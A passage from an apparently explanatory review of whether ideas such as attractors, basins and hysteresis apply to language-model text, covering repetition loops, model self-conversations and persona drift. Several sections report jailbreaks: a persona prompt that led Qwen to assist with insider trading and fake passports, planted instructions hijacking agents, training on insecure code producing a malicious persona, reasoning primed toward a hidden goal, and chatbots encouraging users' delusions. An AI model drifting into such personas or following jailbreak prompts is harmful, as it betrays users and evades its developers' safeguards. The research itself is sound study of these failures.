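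The result changes even more when each output replaces the transcript. In these loops, the model paraphrases its last output, or summarises and negates it. Kaplanski's usual insertion replaces that output as the next state, so nearly every run switches clusters. To separate the model's response from this overwriting, Kaplanski showed the model the inserted text for one step but kept the model's own output as the state, and only 12% to 32% of runs switched. Overwriting accounted for 60 to 80 percentage points of the switching in these loops, compared with 14 to 34 in loops that append to the transcript.

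The same model with the same inserted text can therefore look easy or hard to redirect, depending on the memory rule in the developer's software. An agent with a short memory is harder to hijack for long with one planted instruction, but also harder to correct once it has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues' three-step cycle, which appeared when the model could see one more text, is another effect of the memory rule. The model matters too, since the conversations between copies of Claude settled somewhere different with each generation although the memory rule stayed roughly constant. Kaplanski compared memory rules on GPT-4o-mini and replicated the study only on GPT-4.1 nano, from the same company, so the results may not hold for other companies' models.

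The loop with the limited window comes closest to passing the second part of the test, since most runs are in their old cluster after a push has worn off. Its evidence for the first part is weaker. The clusters come from k-means, which finds groups in any data, and a text on gardening that remains about gardening would count as stable. Kaplanski describes the clusters as patterns in the embeddings, not as proof of classical attractors. Conversations have reached the bliss state from varied starts, but they were not pushed. To complete the test, an experimenter could insert a few turns about a tax return into a conversation that has reached bliss, limit the memory so that those turns drop out, and count how many conversations return.

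### Why these patterns?

One explanation is that repetition amplifies a small bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the bliss state to chains of AI-generated images, in which each picture is a copy of the last and the result ends up far from the original. In a conversation, each model may return its partner's warmth and add a little. Suppose that each reply keeps 90% of the warmth of the one before and adds 0.1, so that

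w′ = 0.9w + 0.1.

Warmth then settles at 1, ten times the amount added per reply, whatever its starting value. After 30 turns, only 4% of any initial difference is left. This rule would pass both parts of the test. If each reply kept all of the warmth, the total would rise forever.

Amplification can't be the full explanation, because some tendencies don't grow. Ko and Geiping had each model fill in a questionnaire about the debate topic after every turn. When the models weren't assigned sides, they settled at different levels of support but didn't drift toward extremes. Amplification also doesn't explain why a given model has its particular bias.

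Training is the likely source of these habits. It would explain why each model has its own region, and why the bliss state vanished between versions of Claude run in the same kind of loop. The two explanations are compatible, since training would produce the 0.1 and the loop would repeat it. Anthropic is unsure whether these habits amount to a personality or are only trained stylistic tendencies. How such a persona holds up with a human user, who brings new topics, is a separate question.

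Some people suggest instead that the models enjoy these conversations. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 transcripts of them, the model described the states in them as positive and joyous. But when instances of Opus 4 could stop talking, they usually did so before reaching bliss, whereas a model that sought it out would be expected to continue.

The February 2026 experimenter instead favoured the idea that two assistants with no task may drift into text so unlike most of their training data that they lose their assistant habits and behave like base models. Conversations between versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training stages, partly fit this. Versions from early in fine-tuning fell into repeated tokens, much like the repetition loops of base models, and later versions were more coherent. The bliss state fits less well, because it also appeared when Opus 4 had a definite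 task. Paraphrase cycles arise from ordinary sentences and an everyday request, so they don't depend on unusual text.

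## Do simulated characters return to themselves after being disturbed?

Users keep disturbing the character a model plays by bringing new topics, provocations and instructions into the conversation. By the two-part test used for loops, the character is a basin if different openings lead to it and if the text returns to it after a disturbance more often than ordinary variation would explain.

### Counting returns

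Suppose that 90% of sailors in stories are polite at any given moment when undisturbed, 30% are polite just after somebody insults them, and 78% are polite 500 tokens later. The insult lowered the share by 60 percentage points, of which it later regained 48, a recovery of 80%. Sailors' moods also change without an insult, so some sailors picked out only for being rude would calm down too.

Later input can also bring a character back. If the user follows the insult with a polite request for directions to the harbour, the sailor's polite reply may only be the usual answer to such a request. Evidence for a basin therefore requires runs that continue without new input, or a comparison in which other characters receive the same input.

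If two characters compete, we should also expect a threshold between them, with slow recovery from a push that stops just short of it. The map f(x) = x²(3 − 2x), which has one basin on each side of ½, illustrates this. Here x = 1 stands for the sailor in character, x = 0 stands for a different character, and each reply applies the map once. After a push from 1 to 0.9, x is back above 0.99 within 2 replies. Recovery takes 6 replies after a push to 0.6 and 12 after a push to 0.51, but a push to 0.49 ends at the other character. A rule with a single basin, such as the one for warmth in self-conversations, has no threshold and recovers from a push of any size.

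Random sampling occasionally moves a simulation from one character's basin of attraction to another's, and the change can look permanent when it isn't. If a simulation leaves the original character with probability 0.01 per reply and returns with probability 0.0001, about 63% of runs leave within 100 replies and almost none return in that time. Over a long enough run, the original character would be present about 1% of the time.

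As in Kaplanski's loops, the outcome should also depend on whether the disturbing text drops out of the context window.

### Can a character turn bad but not back?

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, argued that chatbots are prone to one-way changes of character. Nardo calls a well-behaved character a luigi and its opposite a waluigi, after the Nintendo character Luigi and his villainous counterpart, and claims that training a model to play the first makes the second easier to bring out. One reason is that rules tend to appear near violations of them. For example, a forum rule against discussing pink elephants is evidence that somebody has been discussing them. Another reason is that a detailed description of a character also provides most of a description of its opposite, since the traits only have to be reversed.

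The one-way claim assumes that the model averages over the characters who might be speaking, weighting each in proportion to its prior probability times the probability that it would have produced the text so far. A single rude line removes a luigi from the average because a luigi would never be rude, but polite text hardly counts against a waluigi, which can pretend to be polite. Nardo concluded that waluigis are attractors, and cited published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again. But people tend to publish conversations because they went wrong, so these conversations are a poor sample for estimating how often a chatbot recovers.

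Readers soon found a gap in the logic. Suppose the luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and both start with a weight of one half. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, so after ten the odds are 1,024 to 1. The chance of a B falls so quickly that half of all runs never contain one.

Other readers pointed out that a finite context window changes the result. If the window holds only the last ten letters, the waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1,025, so a B has a probability of at least 1/2,050 at every step and every run eventually contains one. But the luigi can also return. After a B, the waluigi takes 2,046 letters on average to write ten A's in a row, which push the B out of the window. By the Markov property, the run then continues exactly as if the B had never occurred. Over a long run, the window consists entirely of A's about half of the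 time.

The change is strictly one-way only if the waluigi texts form an absorbing set, which requires a waluigi that never writes an A after its first B. Plain sampling rules this out, but the change can still be one-way in practice. If A has probability 0.1 at each step while a B is in the window, ten A's in a row take about 11 billion letters to appear on average. The argument therefore holds only if the waluigi imitates the luigi very well before its first rude line and hardly ever afterwards. Fiction has such villains, but also villains who resume their disguise and gruff characters who turn out to be kind. In the discussion, Nardo conceded that the change isn't inevitable and described waluigis as only approximately absorbing, which makes them metastable.

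One reader predicted that a model trained on conversations in which an assistant slips and then corrects itself would learn a character that corrects itself. Another reader tried Nardo's jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's rules, and got one harmful answer from ChatGPT before it behaved normally again. That trial was informal, but another recovery has been measured more closely.

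### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a way to measure how far a chat model has moved from its usual assistant character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles and answered the same 240 questions in each. Another model judged which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the hidden states of those answers at a middle layer to get a vector for each role. The direction in which the vectors varied most ran from roles such as bard and ghost to ones such as evaluator and consultant. The models' default answers lay almost at the consultant end.

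The Assistant Axis is the average hidden state of default answers minus the average over fully played roles. A position at one end of the axis isn't evidence of a basin of attraction, because any set of points has extremes. Steering along the axis does change the character, though. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With its hidden states pushed away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

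To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each combination of topic, chat model and simulated user. The chat models stayed in their usual range during coding and writing help, but drifted far from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature tended to move it away from the assistant end, while how-to questions and well-defined tasks kept it close. The further one answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

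The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mainly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. That would be evidence against a basin, in which the starting position matters. But they did not put the message and the previous position into the same regression, and successive messages in a conversation are usually similar. If the latest message explained 65% of the variation in position and the effects of successive messages had a correlation of 0.55, a model with no memory of its position would produce the observed 10%, but a model with some memory could produce a similar figure.

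### One conversation that came back

In one case study, a user's opening message told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen started far from the assistant end of the axis and supplied unethical information. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, and requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough explanations, it returned to the assistant's range. Qwen then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently answered similar requests earlier.

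Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an assistant attractor. The return is real and contradicts a strict one-way rule, but it happened in a single conversation in which the user kept asking the kind of question that raises the position on the axis. It therefore looks more like the user pushing the model back than the model returning by itself. The recovery was also incomplete. Qwen still failed to refuse in half of these runs, whereas without a jailbreak the three models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of harmful questions. The jailbreak was still in Qwen's context, so the position on the axis can't have been the whole state.

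They also tried to prevent drift with activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum position, capping replaces a hidden state h by

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

With τ = 5, a state at position 2 moves up to 5, and a state at position 7 stays where it is. Lu and colleagues set the minimum at about the default assistant's average position. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ordinary ability. When they replayed conversations in which a model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation, the capped model suggested contact with other people. Capping keeps states from falling below the minimum, so its success doesn't show whether the models would have come back without it. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant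 character.

### Is it still Paul?

A conversation can return to normal even when the character doesn't. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines an incident with Paul, a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. The software periodically sent Paul an automatic message, called a heartbeat, to check whether anything needed attention. In February 2026, after a series of heartbeats, the agent answered a greeting by treating Paul as somebody else and denying that it could reach the user on Discord, the messaging service they were using. The user objected, and the agent went back to talking as Paul.

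The cause was the software, which sent Paul's description when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the conversation history was still there. Repetition had seemed the obvious cause, but nothing went wrong in 46 tests with the description in the system prompt on every turn, including an exact replay of the incident.

Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. When the description appeared only on the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed after 1 to 15 heartbeats. Some agents treated Paul as a third party, and others replied with the code meant for heartbeats. When the description appeared on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. All ten sessions with only one heartbeat failed, so the experiment couldn't reveal a threshold. The kind of text mattered more than the number of heartbeats. None of 20 agents treated Paul as somebody else when the last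 exchange before the description disappeared was a conversation with a person that included many details about Paul.

The user's objection from the original incident restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions. When the experimenter asked "who am I talking to right now?" in a larger set of recovered conversations, only 1 of 18 agents without the description answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 that still had it. These figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. In another test, where the greeting left out Paul's name, all ten agents without the description seemed normal but identified themselves as Claude when asked.

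This experiment has the controls that the insider-trading conversation lacks, and it shows that a single sign of recovery can be misleading. It doesn't show that the heartbeats did lasting damage to the character, because the recovered agents also lacked Paul's description. Asking the same question of agents that had talked only with a person would be a useful comparison. When Fraile Navarro restored the description within a conversation, all five agents tested spoke as Paul again. Paul therefore behaves like a state that the system prompt holds in place, not one the model returns to without it. Claude, the character the agents fell back to, is a better candidate for a basin of attraction, but the study covers only one model and one starting persona.

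### How many basins?

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which parts of a language model, if any, we should count as minds, and suggest that stable personas are candidates. They define a basin as a region of hidden states that the model tends to enter and resists leaving, and see partial evidence for three basins. One is the assistant. Another is an "evil" persona that can appear when developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. They call the third Aura, a name the philosopher David Chalmers proposed for the seemingly conscious entities that some users believe they have found in chatbots.

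The evidence for the evil persona comes largely from training. Models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on advice about extreme sports changed in highly similar directions. This shows that different training data can lead to similar weights, but it doesn't show how generated text behaves. For generated text, Beckmann and Butlin cite an experiment in which conversations led a model into the evil persona and it was difficult to steer back. This is evidence that the persona is hard to leave, but not that a text returns to it after leaving.

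They argue that the assistant departs from its character only under pressure from the user, but in the drifting conversations, ordinary emotional topics were enough pressure. The case for Aura is similar, since it relies on a conversation that led Qwen to Aura step by step and on a model that researchers had trained to claim consciousness. None of this measures how often a disturbed character returns to itself.

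Beckmann and Butlin also ran two small experiments on what carries a character from one reply to the next. In the first, they applied capping only while Qwen wrote its replies. This kept the replies near the assistant end but barely changed the positions of the hidden states for the user's messages, so the character doesn't seem to be continuously active during a conversation. In the second, they took a conversation that had reached Aura and shifted the stored results for Qwen's earlier replies by about 15% toward the assistant, without changing the words. When asked who it was, Qwen called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten runs without the edit and a language model in all ten runs with it. The stored results for earlier replies thus help maintain the character. Like steering, the edit creates a state that no ordinary prompt would be expected to produce.

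### Closeness and forecasts

Other work uses the word "attractor" for similarity between hidden states. Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, took a 609-word description of an agent's identity, seven paraphrases of it and seven documents about other agents, and ran each through Llama 3.1 8B once. At layer 16, the average distance between the average hidden states was 0.012 for the paraphrases and 0.033 for different agents. The result also held in Gemma 2 9B.

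Vasilenko describes this as a geometric claim, not a dynamical one, despite the title. Texts with similar meanings often have similar average hidden states, so closeness alone is weak evidence of an attractor. The difference also disappeared when Vasilenko used only the last token's hidden state, which at the final layer determines the next token. The model generated no text, so the experiment could not measure drift or return.

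Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, do try to predict generated text. They average the hidden states of the conversation so far to get a vector C. Six desirable phrases, such as "The Earth is round", give a vector B, and six undesirable ones give D. If C·D is greater than C·B, they expect undesirable text at once. If C·B is greater but B·D exceeds B·B, they expect desirable text at first and a shift after about

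n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

further phrases. If B·B is greater than B·D, desirable text should continue indefinitely. For example, if the numerator is −2, the denominator −0.5 and the exponent 0, the shift comes after 4 phrases. If the exponent is 1, it comes after about 11, so small errors in the dot products make a large difference.

On real models, Johnson and Huo tested only whether the formula could predict if the shift would come immediately or later. It was right in 19 of 21 cases, but the cases came from putting three questions to seven models, so they are far from 21 independent tests. They also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm, using labels for undesirable content instead of hidden states. A reply was more likely to be undesirable if more of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (odds ratio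 4.7) or if the user's previous message was (odds ratio 2.7). The length of the conversation made almost no difference.

Undesirable replies also clustered, but weakly. The correlation between neighbouring replies was 0.09, and shuffling the order within each conversation lowered it to −0.07. In a two-state Markov chain, this correlation equals the second eigenvalue. Even if we take the full difference of 0.16 as the eigenvalue, less than 3% of the effect of one reply would remain after two more. Errors in the labels lower the correlation, so the true persistence may be greater.

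These tests measure shifts and persistence, but not recovery after a disturbance ends. The formula allows changes in both directions, and Johnson and Huo give examples in which GPT-2 moved from undesirable to desirable text under greedy decoding. Whether a change is one-way therefore depends on the vectors involved, not on which character is good.

### A character inferred from the text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a different explanation for much of this evidence, without basins. It proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then explain most of what users see. Marks and colleagues draw on the same idea of simulated characters that started semiotic physics, and are unsure how complete their account is.

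Much of their evidence concerns training. A model trained to slip security flaws into code may start to express a wish to harm people, because a person who wrote such code would be more likely to have that wish. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, this wider change disappears, since complying with a request is no evidence of malice. Similar evidence comes from single texts. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal for dangerous AI in stories. Marks and colleagues also interpret the Assistant Axis this way. In their view, training selects a default region among characters that the model could already play, and cues in a conversation can move it to others.

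On the inference account, the model keeps inferring from the conversation which character is speaking. It drifts when the text fits another character better, and returns when new text fits the original character better. This explains why ordinary how-to questions brought Qwen back, why restoring Paul's description worked at once, and why heartbeats, which contain little about Paul, did so much harm.

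The accounts differ most clearly when a disturbance ends and the model continues without new input. Under ideal inference, the model's own text doesn't change a character's probability on average. Suppose the luigi's weight has fallen to 0.6. The next letter is A with probability 0.8, which raises the weight to 0.75, or B with probability 0.2, which lowers it to zero. The average is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as before. Each run settles on one character, but the share that settles on the luigi stays at 60%. In a system with two basins, that share should instead move toward 0% or 100%, depending on which side of the ridge the disturbance left the system.

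| In character just after the disturbance | Much later, under ideal inference | Much later, with a ridge at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Near 0% |
| 40% | 40% | Near 0% |
| 60% | 60% | Near 100% |
| 80% | 80% | Near 100% |

An experimenter could test this by inserting disturbing texts of various lengths, as in the dose-response experiments on loops. Some copies of each run would be asked immediately who is speaking, and others would first continue without further input. Undisturbed runs would give the stochastic floor. The whole text would have to fit in the context window, because the inference result fails once the model loses evidence. None of the studies here made this comparison, since new messages kept arriving in the conversations that recovered.

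The question would also have to be about the character's identity rather than his mood. Sailors in fiction commonly lose their temper and then calm down, so a model that merely inferred "this is a hot-tempered but good-natured sailor" would also write his return to politeness.

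## Which parts of dynamical-systems mathematics apply, and which are only analogy?

Calling a sailor's politeness a basin of attraction implies a prediction about how he will behave after an insult. Some other terms from dynamical systems come with theorems that apply to generated text without modification. Others need a new definition before anyone can measure them, and a few have so far been useful only as vocabulary.

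| Concept | Status for generated text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State, trajectory, Markov chain | Exact | The text in the window fixes the probabilities of everything that follows |
| Stationary distribution | Exact for full windows under plain sampling | Every window can lead to every other, though the proved bound on the time needed is far too loose to be useful |
| Periodic orbit | Exact under greedy decoding | There are finitely many windows, and each has one successor |
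| Noise-driven escape | Exact for word-for-word loops | The softmax has the form of the Boltzmann distribution |
| Folds and period doublings | Exact definitions, but only for the soft-token map | That map is smooth, and its state has a fixed size |
| Attractor | Usable as a metastable set | Plain sampling can leave any loop, so the claim needs a holding time |
| Basin of attraction | Usable as a probability | One prompt can lead to several outcomes |
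| Lyapunov exponent | Usable as a growth rate over a finite run | It needs a stated distance and shared random numbers |
| Phase transition | Usable for a stated text length | With a fixed window, there is one stationary distribution at every temperature above zero |
| Phase space of hidden states | Analogy so far | The newest token's vector doesn't determine what follows |
| Chaos in sampled text | Analogy so far | Near-ties explain why texts diverge, and nobody has measured exponential growth |
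| Conserved energy, KAM theorem | Analogy only | Generation merges trajectories |
| Laws of narrative | Analogy so far | Nobody has specified their relative strengths |

A basin means something different when text is sampled. In the textbook definition, a basin either contains a starting state or doesn't. With sampling, the same prompt might lead to a repetition loop in 70% of runs, so the basin is replaced by a probability for each prompt, and the ridge is the set of prompts where that probability is one half. The probability also depends on the length of the run. If the software ignores the end token, every run under plain sampling will eventually enter a loop, whatever the prompt, so a basin of loops makes sense only for a stated number of tokens.

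### The theorems Kirchner's group hoped for

Kirchner's group named Poincaré's recurrence theorem, the Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser (KAM) theorem and perturbation theory as tools that might carry over. Poincaré's theorem concerns systems that stay within a finite volume of possible states and never compress that volume, such as frictionless planets confined to a bounded region. From almost every starting state, such a system returns arbitrarily close to that state infinitely often.

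For a language model with a full window, the stationary distribution takes the place of volume, because one step of generation leaves it unchanged. The counterpart of Poincaré's theorem is Mark Kac's 1947 formula, which states that the average time between visits to a state with stationary probability π is 1/π. In the two-token model at temperature 1, A has a probability of 2/3 and returns after 1.5 steps on average. For GPT-2, a window of average probability returns about once every 10^4814 tokens. The theorem still holds, but nobody will observe such a return.

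The formula is more useful for large sets of windows. Suppose a model spends 1% of an endless run in loops and stays in each for 200 tokens on average. The average return time, counted from a token inside a loop, is 100 tokens. But in 199 of 200 cases the next token is also in a loop, and in the remaining case the run spends 19,800 tokens outside loops before returning. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge how often loops start. Under greedy decoding, windows outside the loops have zero stationary probability and never recur.

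The KAM theorem concerns frictionless systems that are close to an exactly solvable one. If planets didn't attract each other, each would follow a regular orbit around its star. The theorem shows that when extra forces such as this attraction are small enough, most of the regular motions survive, slightly distorted. It doesn't apply to text generation, which is not frictionless and has no solvable system close to it. Two trajectories of a frictionless system never merge, but with a window of three tokens, 011 and 111 both become 111 when the next token is 1.

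The KAM theorem is also incompatible with attractors. A system that preserves volume can't have attractors in the usual sense, because the states in a large basin would have to squeeze into a much smaller set. The soft-token map does have attractors, and it contracts strongly near them. For eight of its periodic orbits, Jones found that one trip around the orbit shrinks any small deviation to at most 8.6% of its size.

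Perturbation theory, which studies how small changes in a system affect its behaviour, applies better. In the two-token model, raising the chance that B follows A by 0.01 lowers the long-run share of A from 0.67 to 0.65 at temperature 1, and from 0.83 to 0.73 at temperature 0.5. A chain is more sensitive to small changes in its transition probabilities when its starting state affects it for longer.

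### Farid's dictionary

The broadest attempt to sort these concepts is a table by Farid, which covers fifteen concepts and treats layers, training and generation as three separate kinds of time. Farid found no study for six of the entries on layers, one on training and four on generation. Each of the other entries describes a behaviour and marks the correspondence as proved in a model of the system, measured in trained networks, or conjectured.

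| Mark in the generation column | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Proved and measured | Noise-driven escape |
| Proved | Synchronization |
| Measured | Fixed point, linear stability, Lyapunov exponent, criticality, limit cycle, period doubling, phase transition |
| Conjectured | Basin of attraction, metastability |
| No study found | Fractal boundary, saddle and ghost, Koopman operator, conservation law |

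The column makes the case for ordinary text look stronger than it is. The entries for linear stability and period doubling are based entirely on Jones's soft-token map, not on sampled text, and the entry for Lyapunov exponents is based partly on that map. The synchronization proof is about equations for networks of interacting models, not a single model writing a text.

A ghost is the slow region that remains after a stable state has vanished in a fold. Jones measured passages through such regions in the soft-token map, so the cell for ghosts, which now has a question mark, should count as measured by the standard Farid applies to period doubling.

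The Koopman operator describes how functions of a system's state change over time, and it is linear even when the system is nonlinear. For a Markov chain, the transition matrix already does this. In the two-token model, the function that is 1 in state A and 0 in state B has an expected value one step later of 0.9 from A and 0.2 from B, which are entries of the matrix. Finding a small approximation of the operator for a real language model is still an unsolved problem.

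Conservation laws do not apply, because under plain sampling any full window can lead to any other. A quantity that never changes along a run must therefore have the same value for every full window. A quantity can still stay constant on average as the text grows, as a character's probability does under ideal inference.

The conjectured entries concern the terms people use most. Farid proposes testing metastability by measuring how long texts stay coherent at different temperatures. In the soft-token map, where basins have their textbook meaning, Jones ran the 0.5B model from several starting states and found two families of repeating text at 9,675 of 49,152 settings. Jones examined eight places where the family reached from the usual starting state changed. Both families persisted on both sides of the change in two places, a family ended in two, and the other four remained unresolved.

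### What gets in the way

The stability of a repetition loop has to be measured by counting, because distinct texts differ by at least one token and there is no derivative to take. Under greedy decoding, the counterpart of stability is the share of neighbouring texts, those that differ in one token, that lead back to the loop. A full GPT-2 window has about 51 million such neighbours, and those with similar meanings may not behave alike.

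Two embedding models can give different results about whether a disturbed text has returned to its old topic, so Kaplanski considers claims about basins more fragile for text than for systems whose states are directly specified. An experimenter can at least check whether a result holds with a different embedding model.

Because the state also grows, Farid takes statements about loops to be about the most recent tokens, which do not form a Markov chain on their own.

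Each language model learns its own rule from data, whereas one law of motion applies to every pendulum. Jones found that Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters had chaotic soft-token loops, while a mixture-of-experts model from the same family settled down at the settings tested. Larger Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models damped a change in the fed-back token more strongly than smaller ones, but OLMo-2 models did not follow this pattern. Results that use only the softmax and the finite window hold for every model with those features, but results that depend on the size of a logit gap must be measured again for each model, and often for each prompt.

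### Does the vocabulary only rename what people already knew?

Researchers studied repetition loops long before anyone called them attractors, and Kaplanski writes that the new vocabulary doesn't replace that work. Calling a loop an attractor would be harmless but pointless if it led to no new predictions.

The escape law is a weaker answer to this objection than it seems. It follows from the softmax, and Chen and Wang used the same product of probabilities without treating the loop as a potential well. The physics is more useful for choosing what to measure, such as how the temperature needed to escape falls with the length of the run.

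Farid also used it to predict that a mechanical oscillator with two wells and GPT-2 in a loop should leave their periodic regimes at about the same ratio of well depth to noise, if that ratio controls when a system starts to hop. For the lengths Farid observed, the expected ratio was about 4.9 in both. Farid measured determinism, the share of recurrences that belong to repeated sequences. In the oscillator, it rose most steeply between ratios of 3.1 and 5.6. In GPT-2, it rose from 0.37 to 0.82 between ratios of about 5.6 and 12. The GPT-2 runs came from only five prompts and varied widely, so the agreement is rough at best.

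The strongest evidence for the dynamical-systems vocabulary is Jones's forecasts of how long trajectories linger near a vanished cycle. Without the theory of folds, there would have been no reason to expect trajectories to slow down there. But the forecasts concern the soft-token map, which differs from ordinary text generation.

Another objection is that researchers can call almost any cluster an attractor. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), for example, uses the word for the average hidden state of texts that share a concept. Every set of texts has an average, so an attractor of this kind exists whether or not any trajectory approaches it.

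With a stricter definition of an attractor, a study can fail to find one. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) looks for attractors in the sequences of answers a model gives as it continues to reason. It counts mathematically equivalent answers as one state and requires high probabilities of entering the attractor and staying in it. An attractor must also include at least 10 states, so that a handful of transitions can't satisfy the definition. It must cover fewer than 60% of the clusters of answers, because a set that includes nearly everything is easy to enter and hard to leave. The researchers chose these limits before they saw the results.

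In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a loop designed to explore new ideas ran for 50 rounds, and a clustering method found no clusters at any setting tried. A loop can therefore fail the clustering test for an attractor, but this result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the loop has no attractor and no bounded trajectory. A chaotic attractor can keep successive states far apart while the trajectory stays within bounds.

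The remaining objection, that linguistics would serve better, is partly right. The logit gap in a loop depends on which sentence repeats, and Xu and colleagues found that real sentences reinforce themselves faster than random words. Dynamical systems theory doesn't explain that difference, but it lets us calculate waiting times from the gaps, which a grammar doesn't. For Chekhov's gun, the dynamical vocabulary has added nothing yet, and a linguist could run the experiment without it.

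### Hysteresis, a claim that could fail

A system has hysteresis if its current state depends on the direction it came from. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. At 19 degrees, the heating is on if the room has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down.

In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly proposes that a model's modes of behaviour, such as formal writing or refusal, may be harder to leave than to enter. Kelly describes an experiment to test this but does not report running it. A probe trained on the hidden states would measure how strongly the model is in a given mode. The experimenter would find the shortest steering vector that moves the model into the mode, then the shortest one in the opposite direction that moves it out. The asymmetry coefficient is the second length divided by the first.

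Kelly compares the predictions of four explanations. If the model simply responds to the text so far, the coefficient should be about 1. If training caused the asymmetry, the coefficient should exceed 1 for modes that training reinforced, such as refusal, but not for neutral ones such as formality. If the text already written has its own inertia, the coefficient should exceed 1, but the model should leave the mode gradually. If modes are basins, the coefficient should exceed 1 for neutral modes too, and the model should resist weak steering and then change suddenly. Kelly says that gradual exits, or an asymmetry found only in trained modes, would count against basins.

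However, the coefficient measures a preference for one mode rather than hysteresis. Suppose the text so far favours its own register by 3 units and the model favours formality by 1. Leaving formality then takes a push of 4 and entering it takes 2, so the coefficient is 4/2 = 2. Without the model's preference, both would take 3 and the coefficient would be 1, although the text would hold the model in its register just as strongly. Leaving formality also means entering informality, so the two modes' coefficients are reciprocals and can't both exceed 1. A better test would raise the steering strength slowly, lower it again, and compare the two switching points.

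Kelly regards path dependence as the strongest evidence for basins. Path dependence means that two runs reach the same state by different routes and then differ in how hard they are to move. If the runs have the same text and stored results, the Markov property rules out such a difference. If they only have the same probe reading, any difference in their text could explain the result without basins.

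*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) reports hysteresis in an agent whose software kept a separate emotional state. Hysteresis was measured as the area between the paths of the agent's mood as it fell and as it recovered. The area was 0 without the stored state, 4.36 with a simple memory and 21.19 with strong inertia. The researchers built this memory into the software, so the result shows how to measure hysteresis but doesn't show that a language model has any of its own.

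*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) treats a conversation as a two-state Markov chain, in which each reply either does or doesn't show some behaviour, such as stating a falsehood. If earlier replies have no influence on later ones, the two probabilities of staying in the same state add up to 1. The study reports evidence of such influence, or carryover, but a sum above 1 can also come from mixing easy and hard conversations. If half of the conversations have a falsehood rate of 10% and half a rate of 50%, the sum is about 1.19 even if no reply affects the next. Carryover also doesn't establish hysteresis, which requires different switching points for the two directions of change.

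### Which results have other researchers repeated?

The finding that a loop becomes more likely to continue with each repetition is well supported. Xu and colleagues found this in a model trained on Wikipedia, Chen and Wang in eleven newer models, and Farid in GPT-2 and Pythia. Several groups, using different models and hardware, have also traced differences between greedy texts to near-ties between the most likely next tokens. Studies of a critical temperature disagree on its value.

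Other results each come from a single author. Farid ran the loop experiments on a laptop and released the code, so repeating the work would take little computing power. Jones did most of the detailed work on the 0.5B model, although a second cascade of period doublings appeared in a model three times that size. A separate implementation by Jones gave exponents of 0.098 and 0.354 at two chaotic settings, compared with 0.113 and 0.359 in the original scan. This makes a programming error less likely, but it is not a replication by another group.
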